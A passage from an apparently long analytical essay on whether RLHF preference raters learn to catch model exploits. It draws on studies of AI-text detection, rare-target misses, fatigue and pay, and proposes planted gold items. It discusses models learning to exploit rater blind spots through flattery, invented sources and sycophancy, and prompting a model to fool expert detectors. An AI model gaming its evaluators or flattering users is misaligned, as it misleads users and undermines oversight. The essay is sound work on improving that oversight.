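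The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. With feedback, the odds of a correct choice rose by about 5% per trial. Over the whole session, that multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which would raise a person's chance of choosing correctly from 55% on the first pair to 74% on the last. Without feedback, accuracy didn't reliably change. Participants had to pick one passage from every pair, so the improvement came from getting better at telling the passages apart, not from greater suspicion of AI.

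Feedback didn't change how confident people were on average, but it made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without feedback, participants were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating, so they would have done better by guessing. Several of them were consistently wrong, probably because they kept applying a rule that was backwards.

One misleading rule was that the more readable passage must be the human one. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so the rule usually failed. Without feedback, the odds of a correct choice were about eight times higher when the human passage seemed easier to read. With feedback, they were still more than three times higher. This resembles an exploit, since smooth prose biased people's judgments and repeated correction reduced the bias without removing it.

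As in preference rating, people in the experiment compared two texts side by side and had to choose one. The feedback was accurate and immediate, but it never explained what gave the AI away. People can therefore learn from unexplained corrections, at least when they can reread both texts and get another example straight away.

The main difference is how often corrections came. Every pair contained an AI passage and every choice received feedback, whereas the example rater gets a correction about the 3% exploit only once in about 1,300 comparisons.

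Immediate feedback doesn't always help. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch and colleagues gave it to people judging whether AI had written job applications and dating and home-rental profiles, and accuracy didn't improve. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people in Jakesch and colleagues' six experiments were right only 50 to 52% of the time. The texts may have contained too few reliable signs of AI for anyone to learn them. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's view that experience builds skill only in a predictable environment.

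### Three practice rounds

Three corrections with explanations can also help a little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge whether each of five passages came from a person or from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. Untrained workers did no better than chance. The researchers then gave three new groups of 390 workers brief training before the same task.

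One group read instructions about which features to look for and which to ignore. A second group judged three practice passages and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each. The third group did the same with three pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-3 in each pair.

| Training | Correct overall | AI passages recognised | Human passages mistaken for AI | "Definitely" answers |
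|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Three practice passages | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 50% | 44% | 53% |

The fourth column follows from the accuracy and recognition rates that Clark and colleagues report, since half of the passages were by GPT-3.

Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant gain, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Workers given these passages went from 0 to about 0.27 on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of text apart. The practice pairs seem mostly to have made workers more suspicious. Workers given the pairs recognised 14 percentage points more of the AI passages, but also mistook 8 points more of the human passages for AI.

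The practice passages had a bigger effect on what workers paid attention to. In samples of the reasons they gave, comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while comments about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Content was more useful to look at because GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form. But the workers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. They answered "definitely" 65% of the time and were right 55% of the time.

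A preference project that shows new raters a few explained examples might get a similar result. The raters would look in better places and feel more confident, but make only slightly fewer mistakes. Experienced readers may not gain much more from brief practice. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% at recognising AI-written essays after minimal exposure and self-training.

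### A game with feedback after every round

Feedback after every judgment didn't improve everyone's performance in a longer experiment, reported in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). In it, 241 university students played a game with ten-sentence passages, most of which began with human writing and switched to AI writing partway through. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first AI sentence. The game then revealed who had written each sentence and awarded up to five points, depending on how soon after the switch the player had stopped.

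The students came from two sections of a course on AI. One section received basic instructions and fixed course credit for playing for half an hour. These students averaged 46 rounds, and their scores did not improve with practice (a correlation of −0.06). The other section received a detailed guide to AI errors and course credit based on their points. They averaged 148 rounds, and their scores rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42).

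The two sections differed in instructions, incentives and amount of practice, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference in results. Players who kept going longest may have been better from the start, which would raise the later scores even if nobody improved. But in a survey after the game, having read the guide predicted a player's average score better than any other answer did. This suggests people get more from feedback when they know what kinds of error to look for.

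The overall gain was still small. The section with the guide averaged 2.13 points per round and the other section 1.97, while random guessing would earn 1.31.

The players' task was closer to judging quality than most AI-detection tests are. A recipe might call for cream that wasn't in the ingredient list, or for cracking the eggs after whisking them. Players who cited common-sense errors, irrelevance or contradictions as their reason for stopping scored about 2.5 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who cited grammar. Noticing such contradictions would also help a preference rater, who reads answers that are nearly always grammatical.

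Some players learned to exploit the scoring rule. Stopping late earned more points on average than stopping early, and players who called the whole passage human didn't have to give a reason. Dugan and colleagues removed 3,694 annotations from runs in which a player made the same choice at least five times in a row, which affected about a quarter of the players. A preference project that pays by score could face the same problem, because the easiest way for raters to raise their scores may not involve reading more carefully.

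### Months on the same task

Most paid raters work for much longer than these participants did, with much less feedback. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The busiest 1% of those describing images spent the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days on that task.

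The researchers took workers who had completed at least 100 batches and compared the start and end of each worker's time on a task. They counted an annotation as correct if most of the other workers who checked it agreed.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

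Accuracy barely changed, but the time to check one item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Many workers improved over their first few batches and then stayed at the same level. A worker's average accuracy on the first five batches predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that long practice can make people faster without making them more accurate, but weaker evidence about exploits. Workers describing images had almost nothing left to learn, because it is easy to decide things like whether a zebra has stripes. The other two tasks left more room for improvement, but some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous questions, such as why a man in a picture was angry. Nobody had optimised the images or questions to fool the workers. The measure of accuracy also depends on agreement, so it would have missed any mistake that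 most workers shared.

**Showing workers their scores.** Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers adjust their effort to the buyer's standard. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard for an image-checking task. Workers had to get 96% of recent attention checks right under the strict standard, which allowed one mistake in 30, and 70% under the lenient one. Half the workers could see their score and how it changed after each batch, while the others learned only whether the buyer had accepted their work.

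| | Saw their score | Didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Lenient standard | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the standard nor the visible score had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the visible score did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and were held to the strict standard, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it. Like dismissals, such departures can improve a pool of workers even if no one in it learns.

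The controlled experiment tested feedback that consists only of a score. Many raters get such feedback, but the attention checks here were deliberately obvious. One paired a picture of a woman in a white dress with the words "A very tall sailboat". Someone who misses that is probably careless and has no misconception to correct. Hata and colleagues also cite earlier research in which crowd workers did better after receiving outside feedback or reviewing their own work, so the result doesn't show that all feedback is useless.

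Better instructions may help raters more than scores do. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people label images under either clear rules or a vague standard. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate, while a bonus for accuracy added only 3%. The most accurate group had both clear rules and the bonus. It labelled about 87% of images correctly but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group. This supports the idea that raters can learn from guidelines without individual correction, at least when the rules cover the whole task, as they did here.

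### Why some untrained readers are almost always right

The best evidence that people can learn without formal correction comes from a paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, on how well such people detect AI writing. Five freelancers who regularly used AI for writing or editing read 300 articles, half of them written by AI. They received no training and never learned which articles they had misjudged. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

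Other readers do far worse. In the same study, four people who didn't use AI for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles in the first batch but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. That is a d′ of about 0.1, compared with more than 3 for the five experts. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants judged about 40 texts each and were right about 59% of the time. They improved slightly as they went along, but the researchers call the effect of 0.1 to 0.2% practically negligible.

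Russell and colleagues didn't choose their experts at random. One of their first five annotators edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well too. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people who edit for a living may have been unusually careful readers before they ever used AI.

Natural ability could also matter. Milička and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were better at recognising AI text. But people other than these five can also recognise it well. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages.

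People who ask an AI for a draft and then edit it get informal feedback, because they know the AI wrote it. Each draft works like a labelled example, and a professional may see thousands. Using AI doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Milička and colleagues found no relation between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing, and some of the poor performers in Russell and colleagues' study used AI for tasks other than writing. The benefit may come from working closely with the text.

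People who read unlabeled AI text get no correction. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* reports that exposure to mixed human and AI content online doesn't make people better at recognizing AI text, and may make AI text seem more human.

The experts also had easier cues to spot. They read articles of up to 1,000 words, whereas the Czech participants read passages of about 100. The AI had written each article from a title, a subtitle and a few other details, so its usual patterns showed more than GPT-4o's did when it continued 500 words by a human author. For example, 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, which one of the five experts noticed. The experts also had to write a paragraph explaining each decision, and their pay implies that they had four to eight minutes per article. That is at least as generous as the example rater's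 schedule, which allows five minutes for a prompt and two answers.

Informal feedback and longer texts could together explain much of the gap, but the study can't separate them from selection. A useful test would be to recruit ordinary readers at random, have half of them edit AI drafts for several months, and then compare the two groups.

Professional experience seems to help much less when people don't reliably learn whether they were right. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which novice and experienced teachers tried to recognise AI-written student essays. Both groups were overconfident. The novices generally couldn't tell the difference. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but failed on weaker ones, seemingly because they didn't expect AI to write badly. Teachers read many essays but rarely find out for certain whether a student used AI.

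### From spotting AI text to spotting a worse answer

Preference raters already know that both answers usually come from an AI. The typical vocabulary and tidy sentences that helped Russell and colleagues' experts spot AI-written articles would appear in both answers, so they wouldn't show which is better. The experts also didn't rely much on accuracy, so they could correctly label an article as AI-written without noticing that half its facts were wrong.

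Recognising AI text can conflict with judging quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which readers misidentified most AI-generated poems and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty. The readers may simply have liked the poems. A preference rater asked to choose the more beautiful poem would have no reason to penalise one for sounding like AI.

But familiarity could still give raters part of what they need. Someone who reads thousands of AI answers may become good at noticing that a model always ends with an offer of help or praises every question. They would still need feedback or guidelines to learn whether the habit makes the answer worse. The expert testers who felt that OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off may have been in this position, since they noticed a change but didn't identify it as sycophancy.

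This suggests that raters with long experience might need fewer corrections than beginners. If a rater already recognises a model's habits, a single note explaining that one of them is misleading could be enough. No study described here tested late corrections on raters with long experience, so this remains a plausible guess.

The models that wrote the texts in these studies also didn't adapt to people's judgments, as a model does when developers train it on raters' choices. Russell and colleagues came closest to testing this. They paid their experts to list the clues they used to spot AI writing, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. Four of the five experts still recognised at least 87% of these articles, although one of the four also mistook 23% of the human-written articles for AI-written ones.

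The remaining expert recognised none of them. This person had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% when the team switched to o1-pro, which did not yet have the guidebook. The new model used more contractions and slang, which the expert took as signs of a human author. Without feedback, the expert could not find out that this cue had stopped working, and did even worse in the next batch.

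The majority vote hid this failure because the five experts relied on different clues. One looked for repeated names and another for unnatural quotations, so a change that fooled one of them didn't necessarily fool the rest. Having several preference raters judge every pair may give similar protection. If only one person judges each pair, every comparison by a rater whose clue has failed goes into the training data with no other votes to outweigh it.

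Putting a guidebook in a prompt is also a much weaker form of pressure than RLHF. The model had one set of instructions and got no feedback on which articles had fooled the experts. In RLHF, training can reward whatever raters miss, including things no expert would think to put in a guidebook. The experts' success is therefore only limited reassurance about exploits that training has selected because people approve of them.

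The signs change as models improve, even without an opponent. In *Real or Fake Text?*, a university news article about the game (Fischler, 2023), Dugan said that AI's errors have evolved and that people will need to keep training themselves to recognise them. Most of the game's passages came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose common-sense errors would be much harder to find in current models' answers.

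### What one correction may be worth

The Czech experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a few corrections could help the example rater, who initially chooses a good answer over an exploiting one 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the resistant version. The estimate is based on the assumption that each corrected exposure raises the odds of a correct choice as much as each trial did in Milička and colleagues' feedback group. The ranges in the table reflect the statistical uncertainty in that effect, but not the uncertainty about whether it applies to preference rating at all.

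| Corrected exposures | Example | Good answer chosen | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody corrects the rater | 77% | – |
| 1 | Exploit in 3% of comparisons, 5% of work reviewed, four weeks | 78% | 77–78% |
| 4 | Exploit in 3% of comparisons, 20% of work reviewed, four weeks | 81% | 79–82% |
| 9 | Exploit in 25% of comparisons, 5% of work reviewed, four weeks | 84% | 81–87% |
| 17 | As many as the Czech participants had trials | 89% | 84–93% |

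One corrected exposure hardly changes anything, while 17 would make the rater almost as good as the resistant one. At one corrected exposure every four weeks, reaching 17 would take more than a year, and the exploit would have to last that long. Flattery in relationship advice appears in about 25% of comparisons, so the rater could reach 17 in about eight weeks with the same rate of review. The estimate therefore supports the sceptical argument much more strongly for uncommon exploits than for common ones.

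The Czech participants were right on about 11 of the 17 pairs, so they were corrected about six times, not 17. Confirming a correct choice may teach something too, but if all the learning came from the six mistakes, each correction was worth more than the table assumes. A single correction would then take the example rater from 77% to about 80%, which is still a modest gain.

People might learn more from each correction if it comes with an explanation. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, three practice passages with explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by about 25%, or 8% each, only slightly more than the 5% per trial from unexplained answers in the Czech study. The two tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results provide no evidence that explanations make people learn several times faster when the signs are as varied as those of AI writing.

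A few corrections may help much more with exploits that have a simple test than with those that don't. A rater who learns that an answer cited a nonexistent government leaflet can start looking up every unfamiliar source. This doesn't require a trained eye, and one correction could be enough to start the habit. Learning to tell when a confident tone is unearned is more like learning to recognise AI prose, because no single check settles it and the rater has to see how the same tone fits some answers and not others. For exploits of this kind, 17 corrected exposures would probably help much more than one.

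## What rarity, fatigue and haste do to experienced raters

A rater who has learned to catch an exploit can still let it through. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that fatigue and long gaps between encounters weaken what raters have learned. People use "fatigue" for several problems, and only some of them make raters more likely to let exploits through.

| Problem | How it would show in the data | Effect on resistance |
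|---|---|---|
| Tiredness within a session | Errors on gold items rise late in the session and fall after a break | Mostly noise, unless the tired rater falls back on tone or length |
| Drift of standards over weeks | The rater judges a repeated item differently, and most changes go the same way | Weakens or strengthens it, depending on the direction |
| Doing the minimum | Very short times, long runs of one choice, obvious gold items right but subtle ones wrong | Noise if the rater clicks at random, worse if the rater picks whatever looks best |
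| Rarity | The rater misses a larger share of a fault's appearances as the fault becomes less common | Weakens it for faults that the rater has to look for |

A bias toward exploiting answers lowers a rater's accuracy much more than random error does. The resistant version of the example rater picks a good answer over an exploiting one 90% of the time. If this rater clicks at random on a fifth of comparisons, the figure drops to 82%. If the rater instead picks the more polished answer on that fifth, and the exploiting answer is always more polished, it drops to 72%.

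Choosing answers at random also doesn't push training towards the exploit, so the contractor who admitted to this did less to reinforce exploits than a hurried colleague who always picks the longer answer.

### Missing things because they are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, driving hazards and medical images.

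People may miss rare targets for two main reasons: after repeatedly answering "nothing here", they may give up each search sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) didn't reliably change. The true shift in thresholds may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

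Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence of this effect in newly trained airport screeners. The screeners got feedback only during a short block in which targets were common, so feedback may have caused part of the difference. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the effect among expert mammographers in a working clinic. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts radiologists' miss rates as high as 30%. In the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled, professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices' did.

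Boredom may be part of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They state their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, rarity and tiredness would worsen each other's effects on a rater in the fourth hour of reading nearly identical answers.

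### What this means for an exploit in 3% of comparisons

An exploit in 3% of comparisons is about as rare as the targets in most of these experiments, which appeared in 2 to 5% of images. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30%, which corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations if d′ stayed the same. The resistant rater rejects 70% of exploiting answers when half of all answers contain the exploit. After a shift of that size, the rater would reject only about a third, or 14 out of 42 instead of 29.

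This calculation applies when a rater approves or rejects a single answer. When a rater compares answers, a shifted threshold matters as little as general suspicion does, because the rater still has to choose one.

Rarity matters more when the rater must decide whether to look for a fault. A rater who has just checked thirty references and found them all genuine has good reason to skip the next one. So the low-prevalence effect probably weakens raters' resistance to invented sources and hidden errors more than their resistance to padding or flattery.

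Data from a phone game are more encouraging about an exploit that appears in 3% of comparisons. Players of Airport Scanner searched images of luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of trials. The exploit's 3% rate is well above 1%, but the players knew which items were illegal, whereas a rater may never have heard of the exploit.

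Many of these experiments told people after every image whether they had answered correctly. Preference raters rarely get such feedback, and its absence can reverse the effect of rarity. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots from a range between blue and purple and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10% without warning. People then called fewer borderline dots blue if they got feedback and more of them blue if they didn't, as if they had widened the category to keep finding examples. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed about the same either way.

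A rater who gets no correction might do the same with flattery, becoming more suspicious of it without getting better at resisting it. If a new version of the model flatters less, the rater may start to see ordinary politeness as flattery and mark down good answers for it.

People who had feedback first tended to keep their stricter threshold after the feedback stopped. With a second set of images, which showed rounded and bumpy shapes, they didn't broaden the category at all. A rater who is closely supervised for a week and then works alone may also keep the threshold they set that week.

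Caruso and colleagues also found bigger threshold shifts in studies that gave feedback after every image than in studies that gave none. Because feedback is scarce in much real-world searching, they suggest that laboratory results may overstate the effect there. The evidence for raters is mixed. Rare exploits are harder to catch in principle, but the strongest experiments gave people far more feedback than a preference project does.

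### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) records raters' judgments over time in unusual detail. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues followed three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in that language. The students first practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked separately through seven batches of 500 between March and May.

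Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random labelling would produce. With five possible labels, this means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The biggest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

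The run lengths are weaker evidence than they seem, because a modest change in the mix of tweets could lengthen them even if raters were just as careful. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels in those proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6 in random order. A preference project could run a cleaner test by randomising which answer appears on the left. Runs of "left" or "right" should then average two, and a rater with much longer runs is probably not reading the answers.

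Faster labelling didn't explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came between the first two batches, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about, so checking only for fast workers would have missed the problem.

The best predictor was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

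| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to the university calendar. The early batches fell in normal teaching weeks, but the fifth coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. The students spread their work over more days, and by the last batch, the first and last labels on a tweet were over 20 days apart on average. The researchers think that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

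Another explanation is that the students sometimes sat together. Three people working on their own schedules would be unlikely to label 901 of the same tweets within a minute of one another. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. If they did, their conversations inflated the early agreement, which then fell partly because the shared sessions ended.

Long hours are an unlikely cause. Working through 3,565 tweets at 9 to 20 seconds each takes 9 to 20 hours, less than the example rater works in a week. Divided attention and fading interest fit the record better.

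Falling agreement also doesn't prove that accuracy fell, since the tweets had no independent answer key. If one student learned to recognise irony and the other two didn't, agreement would fall while average accuracy rose. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, a distinction that Abdulmumin and colleagues consider truly ambiguous in Setswana political comment. But they report that confusion spread across all pairs of labels in the later batches, which is more consistent with a decline in care.

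### Tiredness and drift in other labelling work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for changes over a much shorter period in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. They analysed the work of 908 people who each had 50 tweets to check for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hateful" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". The tweets were in random order, so the later ones shouldn't have been any milder.

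Tiredness, boredom or getting used to insults could explain this. Beck and colleagues can't separate these causes, partly because each tweet appeared in the same position for everyone who labelled it. The effect is small, but it biases labels in one direction. If preference raters similarly flagged fewer faults as a session went on, exploits would do slightly better later in the session.

Labelling can also improve during a session. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end. Its own analysis can't show how large the effects of fatigue were, because it excluded each person's later labels to avoid them.

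Drift between days can look different from tiredness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two annotators label examples as annoying or not. One found 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. The study also included 80 hidden repeats, and this annotator changed 13 of those labels. Only two changes involved the label "annoying", both towards it. That is too few to confirm a trend, so measuring drift in a single rater evidently takes many repeats.

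### Direct measurements from preference raters

The most direct evidence on preference raters concerns consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each person had a settled preference and recorded it equally reliably on both days, 68% agreement implies that each choice matched that preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

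That is a lot of noise, but random changes mostly cancel out. The agreement figure doesn't show whether the changes went in one direction, as they would if people had become more tolerant of flattery. Three days is also too short to show whether people's judgments drift over the length of a contract.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed people as they compared 60 pairs of stories, partly to check for fatigue. Median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Each pair came to about 1,000 words, so finishing in 108 seconds would require reading over 550 words a minute, even with no time spent rating them. The study kept the data of one unusually fast participant, an English major and professional reader, partly because this person's pace stayed steady. But as the Setswana students showed, a steady pace doesn't prove that a rater's judgment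 is steady.

There is some evidence that unreliable raters are more permissive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who were less consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Excluding the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If carelessness makes raters more permissive, it biases ratings as well as adding noise. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may have produced part of this pattern.

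None of these studies compares a preference rater's accuracy in the first hour with accuracy in the fifth. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed for many such checks. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) simulates tired annotators. It found no published figures for how much fatigue harms specific tasks, so it assumes one, giving a loss of 2% at each level of fatigue as an example.

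### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that give the user immediate comfort and validation, and that many raters in similar conditions may do so at the same time. If so, stress would make raters more susceptible to flattery.

Workers might carry the strain over from reviewing violent or abusive material, or develop it during preference work that includes conversations about abuse and suicide. Evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no direct evidence that preference raters' choices shift in this way, and offer their account as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

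The hypothesis most directly predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers rises with total exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that only vendors and developers hold. Outsiders can check whether models validate users more on distressing prompts than on neutral ones, but such a difference could also come from deliberate training. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

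### Time limits and pay

Raters who know what to look for can still miss an exploit when their time is limited. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, didn't have time to check every quotation. This has the same effect on the training data as a loss of resistance, even though the raters' d′, measured on fair terms, hasn't fallen.

More time helps only if the rater uses it. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the low-prevalence effect, although tasks with strict limits were often easier in other ways. The evidence is mixed on whether making people wait before they answer helps. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which waiting reduced the threshold shift, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes another in which responding more slowly didn't help people find more of the rare targets.

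Higher rewards for rare targets can improve detection. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than when all targets earned the same. But when one target was more frequent and another earned more, frequency had the stronger influence. The people running a preference project would also have to know which answers contained an exploit before they could pay raters extra for catching one.

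Paying per comparison would discourage raters from checking sources. At $15 an hour and 12 comparisons an hour, the example rater earns $1.25 per comparison. If the project paid that amount per comparison instead of by the hour, spending three extra minutes on each one to look up sources would cut the rater's earnings to about $9.40 an hour. A reviewer who checks 5% of the work would rarely notice whether the rater had looked them up. This is an argument from incentives, and the experiments on reward and time limits don't test per-comparison pay on preference raters.

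### Why long-term crowd workers held steady

The crowd workers in Hata and colleagues' study are the best evidence that long service doesn't always wear people down, since accuracy hardly changed even among those who did weeks of work. The Setswana students did far less work, yet their agreement declined as they went on.

Freedom to stop could explain part of this contrast. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk can leave a task when it becomes tiresome, while the students had seven fixed batches to finish. Leaving early protects workers' accuracy because they don't keep rating while tired. Hata and colleagues also analysed only people who had completed at least 100 batches, so the comparison left out anyone who tired and quit sooner.

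But the students were free to choose when they worked, and their agreement was lowest on tweets they labelled far apart in time. The tasks also differed, and describing a picture leaves less room for standards to drift than deciding whether an ironic tweet is negative.

A direct test would randomly assign preference raters either to a fixed weekly quota or to stopping whenever they liked, then compare their d′ on gold items of constant difficulty. Without such a test, freedom to stop is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, it matters for the example rater, who can leave the screen at any time but loses pay by doing so. A contractor who needs the pay from all 29 hours is likely to keep working when tired.

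## Ways to give raters more corrected exposures

The sceptical argument is based on corrections per rater, which may be the wrong measure because a project can tell all its raters what one of them discovers. On a project with 500 people like the example rater, an exploit in 3% of comparisons would come up about 5,200 times a week. If only one in a thousand of those exposures led a rater to report the exploit, the project would still get about five reports in the first week.

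This is probably the best reply to the sceptic, but it only works if the project can turn a report into better judgments.

### From one report to a better model

After a rater notices an exploit, project staff have to confirm it and update the guidelines and examples. Raters then have to learn the changes, and developers have to retrain the reward model on new comparisons. No developer seems to publish how often this whole process succeeds.

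A large pool helps only if each exposure gives someone a chance to notice the bug. If the bug never shows in the time raters have, 5,200 exposures produce no more reports than one would. Raters also need a reason to report what they notice, since those paid per comparison lose money when they stop to write a report.

A project can also fail to confirm a problem that people have noticed, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic April 2025 update. To test a suspicion, the project could show raters pairs of equally good answers, only one of which has the suspect feature. If raters choose the answer with the feature 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. If they choose it 53% of the time, as in the flattery example, the test needs about 2,200, slightly more than the example rater makes in six weeks.

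A pool of 500 raters could make those 2,200 comparisons in under half an hour. Making sure the paired answers are equally good is harder, because it takes someone the feature doesn't fool.

New guidelines can come too late. If an exploit lasts four weeks and the project takes two weeks to turn the first report into a new rule, the example rater has already had half of their 42 exposures. A rule about a general habit, like the instructions that warn OpenAI's contractors about sycophancy, stays useful longer than a rule about one phrase.

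Raters may also skim the new rule or forget it. A project can deal with this by making them practise.

### Planted exploits with immediate feedback

Airports have long used planted examples to keep baggage screeners alert. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners therefore get quick, accurate feedback on threats they might otherwise never see.

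A preference project could do the same with answers. It would build gold items around a confirmed exploit, each a pair in which the exploiting answer is worse, and mix them into ordinary work. As soon as the rater chose, the screen would show which answer was better and why.

Participants in the Czech experiment on recognising AI text had 17 trials with feedback. At 12 comparisons an hour, the example rater could do 17 planted comparisons in 85 minutes, which is about 5% of one week's work and costs $21 at $15 an hour. If the Czech results carry over, this would make the rater almost as good as the resistant version, an improvement that would take more than a year with ordinary review.

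The project could also spread the practice out. If it planted 5% of all comparisons, the rater would get about 17 planted ones a week. Practice would take little of the raters' time, so most of the effort would go into finding and confirming exploits and preparing good pairs. Every rater could use the same pairs.

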